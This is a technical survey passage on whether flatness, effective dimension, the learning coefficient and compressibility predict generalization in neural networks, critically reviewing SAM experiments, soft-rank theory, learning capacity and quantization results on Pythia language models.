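Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) in 2021 as a way to train networks towards flatter solutions. Ordinary gradient descent replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where η is the learning rate. Each SAM update has two steps:

e = ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖

w ← w − η∇L(w + e).

The first step moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, to approximate the point of highest loss within that distance. The second step computes the gradient at this point but applies it to the original weights. An update takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary one because it needs two gradients.

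Among minima with equal loss, SAM's objective is lowest at the one whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is smallest, because that eigenvalue determines how much the loss can rise within distance ρ. In the two-weight ReLU network with minima at (a, 1/a), the largest rise is about ρ²(a² + 1/a²). For ρ = 0.05, this is 0.25 at a = 10 and 0.005 at a = 1.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) often improves accuracy. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, tested it on ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network. With SAM, test accuracy rose from 72.0 to 79.4 percent on CIFAR-10, from 53.0 to 55.6 percent on CIFAR-100, and from 50.3 to 53.7 percent on Tiny ImageNet, where the network started from pretrained weights.

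In 2023, Wen and colleagues examined whether flatness explains SAM's success. They found three cases among two-layer ReLU networks, depending on the data and the exact architecture. In the first, flatness guarantees good generalization. In the second, some of the flattest solutions fail to generalize, and so do the solutions that sharpness-minimizing algorithms find. In the third, some of the flattest solutions fail to generalize, but the algorithms still find solutions that generalize well, so they must favour these for some reason other than flatness.

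A short calculation shows how good and bad solutions can be equally flat. Suppose the inputs have p coordinates, each 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two coordinates. Wen and colleagues used this problem, known as XOR. When a network fits the training data exactly, the trace of the Hessian is proportional to the average squared length of the output's gradient over the training inputs. If the network has one hidden layer with biases, a hidden unit with activation s > 0 and outgoing weight b contributes

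s² + b²(p + 1) ≥ 2|bs|√(p + 1)

to that squared length. The products bs must add up to 1 or −1, so the total is at least 2√(p + 1) for every training input.

A network with four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two coordinates, can reach this minimum and gives the right answer for every input. But a network with one hidden unit per training example can reach it too, if each unit's bias is set so that the unit responds only to its own example. This memorizing network outputs zero for every new input. Its trace is low because each hidden unit affects the output at only one training input, and the trace is computed only on training inputs.

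### Why SAM's gains do not show that sharpness is the cause

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) changes every step of training, so it may do more than lower sharpness. It could lower sharpness partly by rescaling the layers, which doesn't change the network's predictions, and separately reduce test error by leading the network to learn better features. Sharpness and test error would then fall together even though neither caused the other.

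Isolating the effect of sharpness on test error requires changing sharpness and nothing else. Rescaling the layers does this for ordinary sharpness, and test error stays the same. Rescaling doesn't change corrected measures, so an experiment normally has to change the network's function to change them. If test error then falls, it is hard to tell whether the lower sharpness or some other change in the function reduced it.

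Experiments that penalize a measure during training have the same weakness, and their negative results are also hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues point out that a penalty can fail to help because it makes the loss harder to minimize, or because ordinary training already keeps the measure low. Cheng and colleagues distinguish between whether penalizing a quantity helps and whether that quantity explains differences between trained networks. For example, weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights, often reduces test error, but that sum can differ greatly between networks that compute the same function.

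Jiang and colleagues suggest checking whether a measure still predicts the generalization gap once the training choices are known. If learning rate affects both sharpness and test error, the two will correlate across learning rates, but sharpness may have no predictive value among networks trained at the same rate. They describe their analysis as only a small step towards establishing causes.

### Sharper networks with lower test error

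Mason-Williams and colleagues provide more direct evidence that SAM's gains do not depend on flatter solutions. They trained ten networks for each method, with corresponding runs sharing the same initial weights and order of examples. They measured relative flatness, for which a low value means a flat solution, and the Fisher–Rao norm, which is based on how quickly the loss changes when all the weights grow by the same factor. Neither measure changes when the layers are rescaled.

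The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for different values of SAM's radius ρ, where ρ = 0 is ordinary training. Each training accuracy is calculated from the reported test accuracy and the gap between training and test accuracy.

| Radius ρ | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Relative flatness | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 72.0% | 34.6 | 0.032 |
| 0.0025 | 100% | 73.3% | 22.3 | 0.023 |
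| 0.005 | 100% | 74.2% | 57.9 | 0.082 |
| 0.025 | 100% | 77.4% | 70.2 | 0.065 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 79.4% | 75.1 | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | about 93% | 83.5% | 4,876 | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | about 65% | 62.9% | 4,156 | 14.8 |

At the smallest radius, SAM made the network flatter and slightly more accurate. At radii between 0.005 and 0.05, it made the network sharper than ordinary training did and improved accuracy by much more. All of these networks fitted the training data completely. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy rose while the Fisher–Rao norm fell slightly, from 0.479 to 0.427. SAM can therefore improve accuracy whether these measures rise or fall.

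Data augmentation with random rotation and cropping produced a larger contrast, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 88.6 percent and relative flatness to 2,903. Adding SAM raised them further, to 90.8 percent and 4,971. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned, so a sharper solution can come from fitting a more demanding function rather than from memorization.

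Part of the increase may instead reflect lower confidence, which raises relative flatness even if the predicted classes stay the same. The networks trained with augmentation had training accuracies of about 99 percent, or 98 percent with SAM, so they fitted the original images less completely than the baseline did. The same doubt applies more strongly to the two largest SAM radii. The baseline's accuracy of 72 percent is also well below the 89 percent that Keskar and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 in 2016, so the results might differ for well-tuned networks.

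A simpler experiment shows more clearly that sharpness can change while test error stays the same. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to distinguish points on an inner circle from points on an outer one, and moved the circles closer together in steps. Every network classified all the test points correctly, but sharpness increased as the gap between the circles narrowed. A narrower gap leaves less room for the boundary between the classes, so the network has to place it more precisely.

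They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random labels. Relative flatness, which is lower for flatter networks, rose from 33.7 with the correct labels to 47.1 when all labels were random. That last network cannot be expected to beat chance on new images, yet by this measure it is flatter than the SAM network, which has a value of 75.1 and 79.4 percent accuracy. The Fisher–Rao norm rose far more, from 0.03 to 283. But the researchers computed it with the correct labels, which these networks had not learned, and that mismatch alone would produce large loss gradients.

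Some recent evidence still links flatness to generalization. Taleghani and colleagues report a strong correlation between their version of relative flatness and generalization in several families of convolutional networks, and propose using this measure to decide when to stop training. The disagreement may come partly from which networks studies compare. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that flatter solutions had smaller generalization gaps among networks trained without regularization, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. Pooling networks from different training methods can hide or reverse a trend that holds within each method.

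### Sharpness and complexity taken together

PAC-Bayes bounds suggest that sharpness alone is not enough to predict test error. They include the average loss under weight noise, which depends on sharpness, and a separate complexity term for the distance from the reference distribution. Earlier comparisons combined sharpness and complexity into one number using a fixed formula. Cheng and colleagues kept them separate and tested only a weaker prediction, that a network with both lower sharpness and lower complexity than another should have the smaller generalization gap.

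For each architecture and dataset, the study varied the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum, and kept between 24 and 58 networks whose training loss was at most 0.01. It multiplied the curvature along each weight by the weight's square to cancel the effect of rescaling. It also measured sharpness at a much larger scale, by adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half of each weight's size and recording the average rise in loss. The study's most successful complexity measure was the function norm, which is the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs after subtracting the average over classes.

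The table gives the percentage of pairs that each measure put in the wrong order. The percentage for the combination includes only pairs on which large-scale sharpness and function norm agree.

| Network and dataset | Trace | Large-scale sharpness | Function norm | Large-scale sharpness and function norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 55.4 | 13.3 | 25.7 | 1.5 |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 21.2 | 24.1 | 2.8 |
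| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 46.0 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 1.7 |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-100 | 84.8 | 26.6 | 12.0 | 9.4 |
| WideResNet without batch normalization, CIFAR-100 | 58.1 | 46.3 | 29.1 | 31.3 |

The rescaled trace does about as well as chance for most of the networks, and for the vision transformer it mostly gives the reverse order. Large-scale sharpness does much better in four of the five rows. This fits the earlier finding for losses such as δx² + x⁴, where the second derivative describes only a tiny region around the minimum. The choice between the trace and the largest eigenvalue mattered far less than the scale of the noise.

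The error rates in the last column are low partly because they leave out the difficult pairs. For ResNet-18, the three error rates imply that the two measures agree on about 63 percent of pairs, so the combination makes no prediction for the other 37 percent. If the measures made mistakes independently, counting only the pairs on which they agree would by itself lower the error rate to about 5 percent. The observed rate is 1.5 percent, so the measures do complement each other, but by less than the table suggests.

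Cheng and colleagues also measured the gap in loss, not in classification error, which may favour the function norm. Doubling all of a network's outputs doubles the function norm without changing any predicted class. It also makes wrong predictions more confident, which increases their loss. All the networks have a training loss near zero, so the gap is almost the same as the test loss. The function norm may therefore predict the gap partly because it reflects overconfidence. Large-scale sharpness may have the same advantage, because noise this strong causes many mistakes and larger outputs increase the loss from each mistake. The results may therefore not hold for test error.

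The combination fails for WideResNet without batch normalization, a technique that standardizes the values inside the network during training. Almost a third of the pairs on which the two measures agree are in the wrong order, and none of the other 15 combinations does much better. Cheng and colleagues do not settle whether this failure calls for better measures of sharpness and complexity or for a third factor.

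### Proofs for two-layer networks

In *Flatness and Generalization*, Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) look for conditions under which flat solutions provably generalize. They study multi-index models, in which the label depends on only a few directions in the input space. The inputs are Gaussian with p coordinates, and the number of examples n equals p. The network has one hidden layer without biases and at least n hidden units, so it can fit the data exactly with solutions that generalize well and with solutions that generalize badly.

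They state that, for ReLU, a solution whose hidden weights are poorly aligned with the directions that matter has a trace at least about √n times the smallest trace of any exact fit, even after the most favourable rescaling of the layers. They also state that every exact fit whose trace is within a constant factor of the smallest has a population loss that shrinks towards zero as n grows. This second result requires little noise in the labels, a network that can approximate the true function well, and a true function that is a sum of terms depending on one direction each.

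The proof is consistent with the rescaling argument of Dinh and colleagues because it concerns only the flattest solutions, and rescaling can flatten a solution only so far. If every hidden unit has incoming weights of length 1 and responds to about half the examples, the lowest trace that rescaling can reach is about √p times the sum of the absolute outgoing weights. A well-aligned network can fit the labels with a much smaller sum than a poorly aligned one. Flatness helps here, as in the two-weight network, because it favours small weights.

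However, the calculation for XOR shows a problem with the condition n = p. With only p examples in p dimensions, one can almost always choose a ReLU unit that responds to only one training example, even without a bias. A memorizing network made of such units fits the data exactly. With suitable scaling, its trace is as small as that of any exact fit, by the same inequality as before, but it predicts poorly on new inputs. For ReLU, the theorems must therefore require more than p examples or some condition that rules out such networks.

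Biases make the problem worse because Gaussian inputs are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, so a unit with a bias can respond to only one example even when n is much larger than p. Vardhan and colleagues state that their results extend to networks with biases, but for ReLU this claim conflicts with the calculation. A proof that flat solutions generalize has to exclude units that respond to single examples, for instance by limiting the number of hidden units.

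Even where such a theorem holds, it covers only solutions whose trace is close to the smallest possible. The experiments on image classifiers compare networks whose traces may all be far above that minimum, and the theorem does not predict which of two such networks has the lower test error.

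## Effective dimension and the learning coefficient in image classifiers

The effective dimension and the learning coefficient λ count directions instead of measuring steepness. Researchers have also tested both on image classifiers, but mostly in separate experiments.

### Effective dimension and double descent

As a network gets wider, its loss on new data often falls, rises to a peak, and falls again. The peak comes at about the width where the network can only just fit its training data. This pattern, called double descent, is a problem for using the parameter count as a measure of complexity, because the count keeps growing with width.

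In 2020, Maddox and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-100 and computed the effective dimension from the 100 largest Hessian eigenvalues, using only the training data. Among networks wide enough to fit the data, both the effective dimension and the test loss fell as width grew. With the original labels, double descent appeared in test loss but not in test error. They corrupted 20 percent of the labels to produce it in test error as well.

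Their explanation is that a network at the peak can fit the data only with precisely set parameters, so the loss rises steeply in many directions. In wider networks, flat regions take up much more of the parameter space, so training reaches them more easily.

Counting only steep directions makes sense if the flat ones have little effect on predictions. Maddox and colleagues checked this on a network with 2,181 parameters that separates two classes of points in a plane. They moved the weights along the 500 flattest directions by about half the length of the weight vector, and the network still classified every point the same way. A move 100 times smaller along the three steepest directions visibly changed the boundary between the classes.

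They also varied the width and depth of convolutional networks. Wide, shallow networks fitted the training data but had high test loss and high effective dimension, while both were lower in deeper networks. The table gives correlations across networks with low training loss. Two of the measures are 1/σ², where σ is the largest amount of weight noise that raises training error by no more than 10 percentage points. The path norm combines the squared weights along every path from input to output.

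| Measure | Test loss, ResNet18 | Test error, ResNet18 | Test loss, convolutional | Test error, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 1/σ², equal noise on all weights | −0.84 | −0.74 | −0.86 | −0.79 |
| 1/σ², noise scaled to each weight | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Path norm | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Logarithm of path norm | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

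The logarithm of the path norm does about as well as the effective dimension, although it is computed from the weights alone. Maddox and colleagues started using the logarithm after trying many ways to improve the path norm, and they regard the result as an unexplained correlation.

The ResNet18 networks differ only in width, which causes the same problem as varying only the batch size. For example, the equal-noise measure rises with width largely because the same noise on more parameters moves the weights further, so it has a strong correlation with the wrong sign.

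The estimate also cannot exceed 100, because it uses only 100 eigenvalues. In a network with ten million parameters, omitted eigenvalues averaging 1/100,000 of the cutoff would add another 100 to the effective dimension.

The effective dimension may fall with width partly because of confidence, which lowers it just as it lowers relative flatness. In a two-class problem, a network with a training loss of 0.001 has about 86 times less curvature than one with a loss of 0.1, if their outputs are equally sensitive to the weights. With a fixed cutoff, the more confident network can therefore have a lower effective dimension even if its outputs depend on just as many directions in weight space.

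Maddox and colleagues report the same pattern in linear regression with 200 examples, 20 informative features and a growing number of pure noise features. But if the cutoff and the scale of the features are fixed, adding features cannot lower the effective dimension. The nonzero Hessian eigenvalues are those of a sum with one term per feature, and each term is a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, so adding a feature cannot lower any eigenvalue. The reported fall must come from something that changes with the number of features, such as their scale or the cutoff.

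### The soft-rank theorem

Shoham and colleagues use a criterion that Takeuchi published in 1976 to argue that the effective dimension, which they call the soft rank, should predict the generalization gap.

Let w* be the weights that minimize the population loss, and C the covariance matrix of the gradients of the individual losses there. On a random sample of n examples, the slope of the training loss at w* is not exactly zero but a random vector g with covariance C/n. If the loss is quadratic, training moves the weights by −H⁻¹g. This raises the population loss by ½gᵀH⁻¹g and lowers the training loss by the same amount. Averaging the difference over samples gives

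expected gap ≈ Tr(CH⁻¹)/n.

In a regular model that contains the true distribution, C = H and the gap is d/n, which is the basis of Akaike's criterion for comparing models. This value agrees with Watanabe's 2ν/n, since ν = d/2 in that case.

Weight decay with coefficient α adds α to every eigenvalue of the Hessian. If C = H still holds, the formula becomes

expected gap ≈ Tr(H(H + αI)⁻¹)/n = effective dimension/n.

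The equality C = H holds if the network is calibrated and if its errors and confidence are uncorrelated with certain derivatives of its outputs. Of the images that a calibrated network gives an 80 percent chance of showing a cat, 80 percent do. Shoham and colleagues show that if C = H and α is fixed, n times the expected gap tends to a limit no larger than the effective dimension. This limit equals the effective dimension up to an error of order α if w* stays bounded as α goes to zero.

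A network at a minimum of the loss with weight decay cannot be exactly calibrated unless its outputs are all zero. Shrinking the last layer's weights by 0.1 percent shrinks all the outputs by 0.1 percent. If the network is calibrated, this does not change the population loss to first order, because the predictions are already right on average. But it does lower the penalty to first order, so the original weights could not have been a minimum of the penalized loss. In the two-weight example, weight decay makes the network multiply its input by 1 − α/2 instead of 1.

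The theorem is therefore best read as an approximation for weak weight decay. But when weight decay is weak, the effective dimension of a fixed matrix differs from its rank only by a term of order α, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either measure.

### Confident mistakes

Without calibration, the gap depends on Tr(C(H + αI)⁻¹), so C matters as well as the Hessian. Shoham and colleagues observe that C is often roughly proportional to the Fisher information matrix, which at a minimum is usually close to H. This gives

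expected gap ≈ (squared error/uncertainty) × effective dimension/n.

The squared error compares the predicted probabilities with the correct labels. The uncertainty is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, averaged over examples. For a calibrated network, the ratio of the squared error to the uncertainty is 1.

Suppose a network is always 99.9 percent confident but wrong on 5 percent of new images. Its squared error is about 0.1 and its uncertainty about 0.002, so the ratio is 50, and the gap is 50 times what the effective dimension alone would predict. If the network classifies every training image correctly with the same confidence, the ratio on the training data is 0.001, which does not reveal the larger gap. Shoham and colleagues conclude that they can reliably estimate only the effective dimension from training data, and that it becomes less informative as overfitting increases.

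They tested this on three small architectures trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They reduced every image to 7 × 7 grey pixels so they could compute the full matrices. The table gives Kendall's τ between the generalization gap and each measure, computed from the Fisher information matrix on the training data.

| Measure | Kendall's τ | Depends directly on α |
|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.84 | yes |
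| ½ Σ log(1 + h_i/α) | 0.82 | yes |
| Effective dimension, diagonal entries only | 0.68 | yes |
| Trace | 0.28 | no |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 | no |

The effective dimension orders 92 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 64 percent for the trace. The complexity part of the free energy for a quadratic loss does almost as well as the effective dimension.

However, the experiment varied the weight-decay coefficient α over a ten-millionfold range. Stronger weight decay usually narrows the gap, and it also lowers the first three measures through their formulas, even if the eigenvalues stay the same. It does not lower the trace or the largest eigenvalue in this way. Comparing networks trained with the same α, as in the grouped comparisons of Jiang and colleagues, would show how much of the 0.84 comes from the eigenvalues.

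### Does a degenerate network have a unique minimum?

The theorem assumes that the population loss plus the penalty has a single minimum, which the trained weights approach as n grows. Shoham and colleagues say they assume this for simplicity. Exchanging two hidden units produces another minimum, but this is harmless if the trained weights stay close to one of these minima.

Weight decay can also leave a continuous set of minima. One example is a linear network with one input, two hidden units and one output, trained to reproduce its input. The penalized loss is lowest when each hidden unit's incoming weight equals its outgoing weight and the squares of the two incoming weights sum to 1 − α/2. These minima form a circle. Along the circle, the Hessian of the unpenalized loss has eigenvalue −α, so the denominator of h/(h + α) is zero. The Fisher information matrix has eigenvalue 0 in the same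 direction and contributes nothing. Since the network computes the same function everywhere on the circle, the argument can be repaired by considering only directions that leave the circle.

Spare units are a more serious problem. Suppose a network computes w₁w₂x, the inputs have mean square 1, and the labels are pure noise with variance 1. The penalized population loss then has a unique minimum at w₁ = w₂ = 0, where the Fisher information matrix is zero. The theorem therefore predicts that n times the gap tends to zero.

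In a sample, however, the inputs and labels have a chance correlation of about 1/√n. The trained weights stay at zero only if this correlation is smaller than α. With α = 0.0005, a common setting, a correlation that small typically requires more than 4 million examples. With 50,000 examples, the correlation is typically 0.0045, and the unit fits the noise. For such a sample, n times the gap is about 0.89, almost as much as for an ordinary parameter.

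The measure works better than the theorem here. At the trained weights, the effective dimension is 0.94, close to 0.89, because the unit has switched on and the loss now curves. The experiments measured trained networks, so they could succeed even where the sample is far too small for the theorem's limit to apply.

### The estimated learning coefficient of ResNet18

The learning coefficient λ does not require a unique minimum, but for image classifiers it is available only as a sampling estimate. Lau and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They varied one training setting at a time and repeated each run with five random seeds:

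- learning rates from 0.005 to 0.2, with batches of 512 images
- batch sizes from 16 to 1,024, with a learning rate of 0.01
- momentum from 0 to 0.9, which controls how much of the previous step each new step keeps, with a learning rate of 0.05

A higher learning rate, a smaller batch size and higher momentum each gave a lower estimated LLC and higher test accuracy. The training loss was near zero in most runs, so it could not be used to tell them apart. The learning-rate and batch-size experiments gave similar results when repeated with momentum. Stronger weight decay also lowered the estimated LLC. Lau and colleagues removed negative and divergent estimates by hand, which they describe as rare.

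The results are consistent with the idea that these settings lead training to simpler solutions. However, the learning rate could affect λ and accuracy separately, so the lower λ may not have caused the higher accuracy. The figure also includes no Hessian measure, so it can't establish whether λ is better than older measures. Sharpness might well have followed the same pattern, since Keskar and colleagues found flatter minima with small batches, and gradient descent with learning rate η on a quadratic loss diverges if any curvature exceeds 2/η. This limit is 400 for a learning rate of 0.005 and 10 for 0.2.

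The sampler's settings make it even harder to separate the estimated LLC from sharpness. Lau and colleagues used a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and, for the learning-rate runs, chains of 3,000 steps, of which they kept the last 10 percent. On a quadratic loss, a direction with curvature 1 would reach about 93 percent of its full contribution by then, compared with 23 percent for curvature 0.1 and 3 percent for curvature 0.01. Flattening the loss in all directions would therefore lower the estimate without changing λ or the rank. Higher confidence on the training images flattens the loss in this way, and networks with training loss near zero can still differ greatly in confidence.

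The networks are also not at exact minima. If a classifier gets every training image right, multiplying its last layer by a number above 1 lowers the training loss further, so no finite weights minimize it. This can make the estimate too low, but the error is small because the loss cannot fall below zero. For a training loss of 0.001, the error is at most about 5.

### Learning capacity

Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, measure complexity by how quickly the test loss falls as the training set grows. If U(n) is the expected test loss after training on n examples, then

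learning capacity = −n² × dU/dn.

If the test loss after training on n samples follows L₀ + c/n, the learning capacity is c. For a Bayesian predictor, the excess loss is λ/n for large n, where λ is the learning coefficient, so the learning capacity tends to λ. At smaller n it can be much lower, because the data determine fewer directions. The name comes from heat capacity in physics, with 1/n corresponding to temperature.

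To estimate it, Chen and colleagues trained 100 networks at each of 14 sample sizes, measured the loss on examples held out from training, fitted a smooth curve to the results and calculated its slope. The table gives their values at 50,000 examples. The digits task was to tell even digits from odd ones.

| Network and dataset | Parameters | Test loss | Learning capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 78,902 | 0.09 | 609 ± 560 |
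| LeNet, handwritten digits | 43,746 | 0.04 | 231 ± 204 |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | 262,238 | 0.53 | 4,571 ± 1,700 |
| Wide-ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 298,542 | 0.43 | 5,805 ± 1,145 |

For Wide-ResNet, the learning capacity divided by n is 0.12 nats, a plausible excess loss, whereas half the parameter count divided by n would be 3 nats. Learning capacity also depends on the data, as λ does. The learning capacity of the same fully connected network on artificial data fell from 1,117 to 70 when almost all the variation in the inputs was along a single direction.

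Chen and colleagues averaged the losses of individually trained networks instead of averaging predictions over the posterior, so the values are not direct estimates of λ. A second version used a sampler instead of repeated training and gave much higher values.

Chen and colleagues report that, at a given sample size, networks with a lower learning capacity have a lower test loss. The relationship is loose, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.40 on the digits and 0.22 on CIFAR-10. At 50,000 examples, Wide-ResNet has both the lower test loss and the higher estimated capacity, although the uncertainties overlap. Some correlation is also expected because learning capacity is calculated from test losses. If the c/n law holds exactly, the excess loss is the learning capacity divided by n. The effective dimension can be computed without held-out examples.

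The same limits apply to their result on double descent. When they plotted test loss against learning capacity instead of parameter count, test loss rose steadily at sample sizes from 200 to 10,000, with no second descent. At 50,000 examples, the sample size at which they demonstrated double descent, the slope was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Chen and colleagues also compared learning capacity with the number of Hessian eigenvalues above a cutoff, using the same two architectures on the digits but separately trained networks. This is close to comparing λ with the effective dimension. For the fully connected network, Kendall's τ between learning capacity and the eigenvalue count was 0.99, but much of that agreement could arise because both tend to grow with the number of examples. For LeNet, τ was only 0.2 and not statistically significant. Chen and colleagues describe the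 two quantities as of the same order, but on a quadratic loss the learning capacity should equal half the count, so if it matched the full count, it would be twice the expected value.

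## Language models and how far they can be compressed

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text before it. Nobody knows the exact learning coefficient λ of such a network, so estimates of λ have to be checked against something else. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) compares them with compressibility, which is how coarsely a model's weights can be stored before its loss rises by a set amount. The paper supports this comparison with a theorem about description length and a less formal argument about rounding.

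### A code whose length depends on λ

Suppose a sender wants to transmit n examples to a receiver who knows the network's architecture but not its weights. With a two-part code, the sender first describes one of the distributions the network can produce, then uses it to encode the examples. An outcome of probability p has code length −log p. The excess length is the total length minus the length needed to encode the examples with the true distribution.

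The network can produce infinitely many distributions, so sender and receiver agree on a finite list. Every distribution the network can produce must lie within a Kullback–Leibler divergence ε of one on the list. The description of a listed distribution has length

log(total parameter volume / volume of parameters within ε of that distribution).

Distributions that take up more of the parameter space therefore have shorter descriptions. By the volume law, the description length is about λ log(1/ε) for small ε.

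The best choice of ε is proportional to 1/n. A tolerance k times larger would save about λ log k on the description but could lengthen the encoded examples in proportion to k. A much smaller tolerance would lengthen the description for almost no benefit, because the best-fitting distribution is itself about 1/n away from the truth. With this choice, Urdshals and colleagues prove that

excess length = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded random term.

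For a million examples, the complexity part of Watanabe's free energy has a leading term of about 20 bits for a regular model with two parameters. For a two-parameter model whose excess loss is x²y⁴, the leading term is only 5 bits.

The theorem requires independent examples, a model that contains the true distribution, and a minimum probability for every outcome. It also uses the smallest λ among the settings that produce the true distribution, but training may reach a setting with a larger λ.

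For language models, Urdshals and colleagues suggest treating each full window of text as one example. The bounded term can then be very large, because the constants in the proof grow with the number of possible windows. A window of 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000 has roughly 10^9,600 possible values, which leaves an uncertainty of more than 22,000λ in the description length. By comparison, λ log n is only about 19λ for a training set of 300 billion tokens. The true uncertainty may be much smaller, but the theorem does not show that λ log n is the main part of the length at any realistic n.

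### From description length to rounding

Quantization stores each weight as the nearest point on a grid. If the grid spacing is s, each cell of the grid has volume s^d. Urdshals and colleagues set this equal to the volume of parameters with excess loss below ε, which is roughly ε^λ. The number of levels N available to each weight is proportional to 1/s, so

bits per parameter = log₂ N ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

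Unlike the result about codes, this is not a theorem. Rounding is safe if the whole cell around the minimum fits inside the low-loss set. Urdshals and colleagues compare the volumes of the cell and the set, which they call a "surrogate" for that condition, but a cell can have the same volume as the set and still stick out of it.

The loss x², with y free, shows how much the two conditions can differ. Here λ = ½ and d = 2, so for ε = 0.0001 the formula gives a spacing of 0.1. A square cell of that width centered at x = 0 reaches x = 0.05, where the loss is 25 times the tolerance. The loss stays within the tolerance throughout the cell only if the width is at most 0.02. The formula gives about the right total number of bits for a grid that assigns them all to x, but ordinary quantization assigns as many to y as to x.

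The mismatch grows with the number of parameters. If r directions have similar curvature and the rest are free, a cell fits only when s is around √ε, however small r is. But the formula gives s = ε^(r/(2d)), which is close to 1 when r is much smaller than d.

Rounding errors usually resemble random noise more than the worst case within a cell. If each error is independent and uniform between −s/2 and s/2, a quadratic loss rises on average by s²/24 times the trace of the Hessian. This average increase reaches the tolerance ε at a spacing of s = √(24ε/trace), so the number of levels needed grows with the square root of the trace. Close to a minimum, sharpness, as measured by the trace, therefore predicts resistance to rounding better than λ does. At larger spacings, higher-order terms also matter.

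### Pythia models

Urdshals and colleagues tested the relation on Pythia, a family of openly released language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They used models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and checkpoints from steps 2,000 to 90,000, leaving out later ones because training appeared unstable. For each checkpoint, they found the smallest N for which quantization raised the loss by no more than 0.5. They chose the range of the grid to minimize the loss.

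A tolerance of 0.5 nats per token is large because it corresponds to multiplying the model's perplexity, its effective number of choices for each token, by 1.65. This tolerance was chosen because the loss curves bent sharply there. Other tolerances gave similar patterns.

Within each model, N rose with the estimated λ. Straight-line fits had an R² of at least 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit, but they used only a selected range of each model's checkpoints. The plots show the excluded checkpoints as transparent points.

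The formula predicts that log₂ N, rather than N, is linear in λ. The paper describes its results as a linear relation with N itself and cites the formula as predicting it, but its introduction describes a linear relation with "compressibility measured in bits", which would be log₂ N. The high R² does not show which relation holds, because a straight line would fit N with an R² of 0.99 even if N grew exponentially and doubled across an evenly spaced range of λ.

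A more serious problem is that the formula accounts for too few bits. At a tolerance of 0.5, log₂(1/ε) equals 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per parameter, which is at most half a bit because λ cannot exceed d/2. The coarsest usable grid in the experiment has three values and counts as 2 bits, so most of the bits must come from constants that the formula omits.

The estimated values of λ are only in the hundreds, which Urdshals and colleagues consider unrealistic for such large networks. By the formula, a rise of 500 in λ would add less than a ten-millionth of a bit per parameter in the largest model, so these estimates cannot explain the measured changes in N. The experiment supports a correlation between estimated λ and compressibility, but it does not support the formula.

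Curvature could produce such a correlation even if the true λ stayed constant. The sampler's settings, γ = 300 and nβ = 30, correspond to a curvature cutoff of 10 on a quadratic loss. If directions with curvature below 10 became steeper during training, they would raise the estimated λ, and the network would also need a finer grid.

The experiments included other ways of compressing or disturbing the weights:

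| Change to the weights | Relation to estimated λ |
|---|---|
| Quantization, with the range chosen to minimize loss | N rises, with close linear fits |
| Quantization, with the range set by the largest weight | N rises, with worse linear fits |
| Factorization into smaller matrices | Mostly less compressible as λ rises |
| Noise proportional to each weight | Mostly less tolerant of noise as λ rises |
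| Equal noise on all weights | No simple relation |
| Removal of random attention heads, then retraining | Not compared |

To compress models by factorization, Urdshals and colleagues discarded the smaller singular values of the weight matrices in selected layers. They measured the fraction of parameters that remained when the loss had risen by 0.5. This fraction mostly increased with the learning coefficient λ, but in the 6.9-billion-parameter model it levelled off late in training. In the smallest models it was always close to 1, because most of the parameters were in the embedding matrices, which the researchers did not factorize.

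For pruning, they set the weights of randomly chosen attention heads to zero and retrained the network for 1,000 steps. The resulting loss curves were too irregular to compare with λ. The results for equal noise may reflect growth in the weights during training, which makes a fixed amount of noise relatively smaller. Growth in the weights can also affect quantization, because covering a wider range at the same spacing takes more levels.

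### Training time and the learning rate

Each linear fit covers a single training run, in which estimated λ and N both rise with the number of steps. Urdshals and colleagues found that plots of N against training step looked much like plots of N against λ. Any other quantity that rose steadily during training could have given a similar fit.

The learning rate is another possible cause. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) measured the effect of rounding in six families of language models, with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the rounding error stayed roughly level through trillions of tokens at a constant learning rate, and rose sharply only when the learning rate began to fall.

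Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues also trained a model with 160 million parameters and lowered its learning rate after different amounts of data, up to 100 billion tokens. The rounding error after each decay was similar, so the amount of data mattered much less than the learning rate. Averaging the weights of several models also reduced the error. They connect these effects to flatter minima, which fits with how the learning rate limits curvature in gradient descent.

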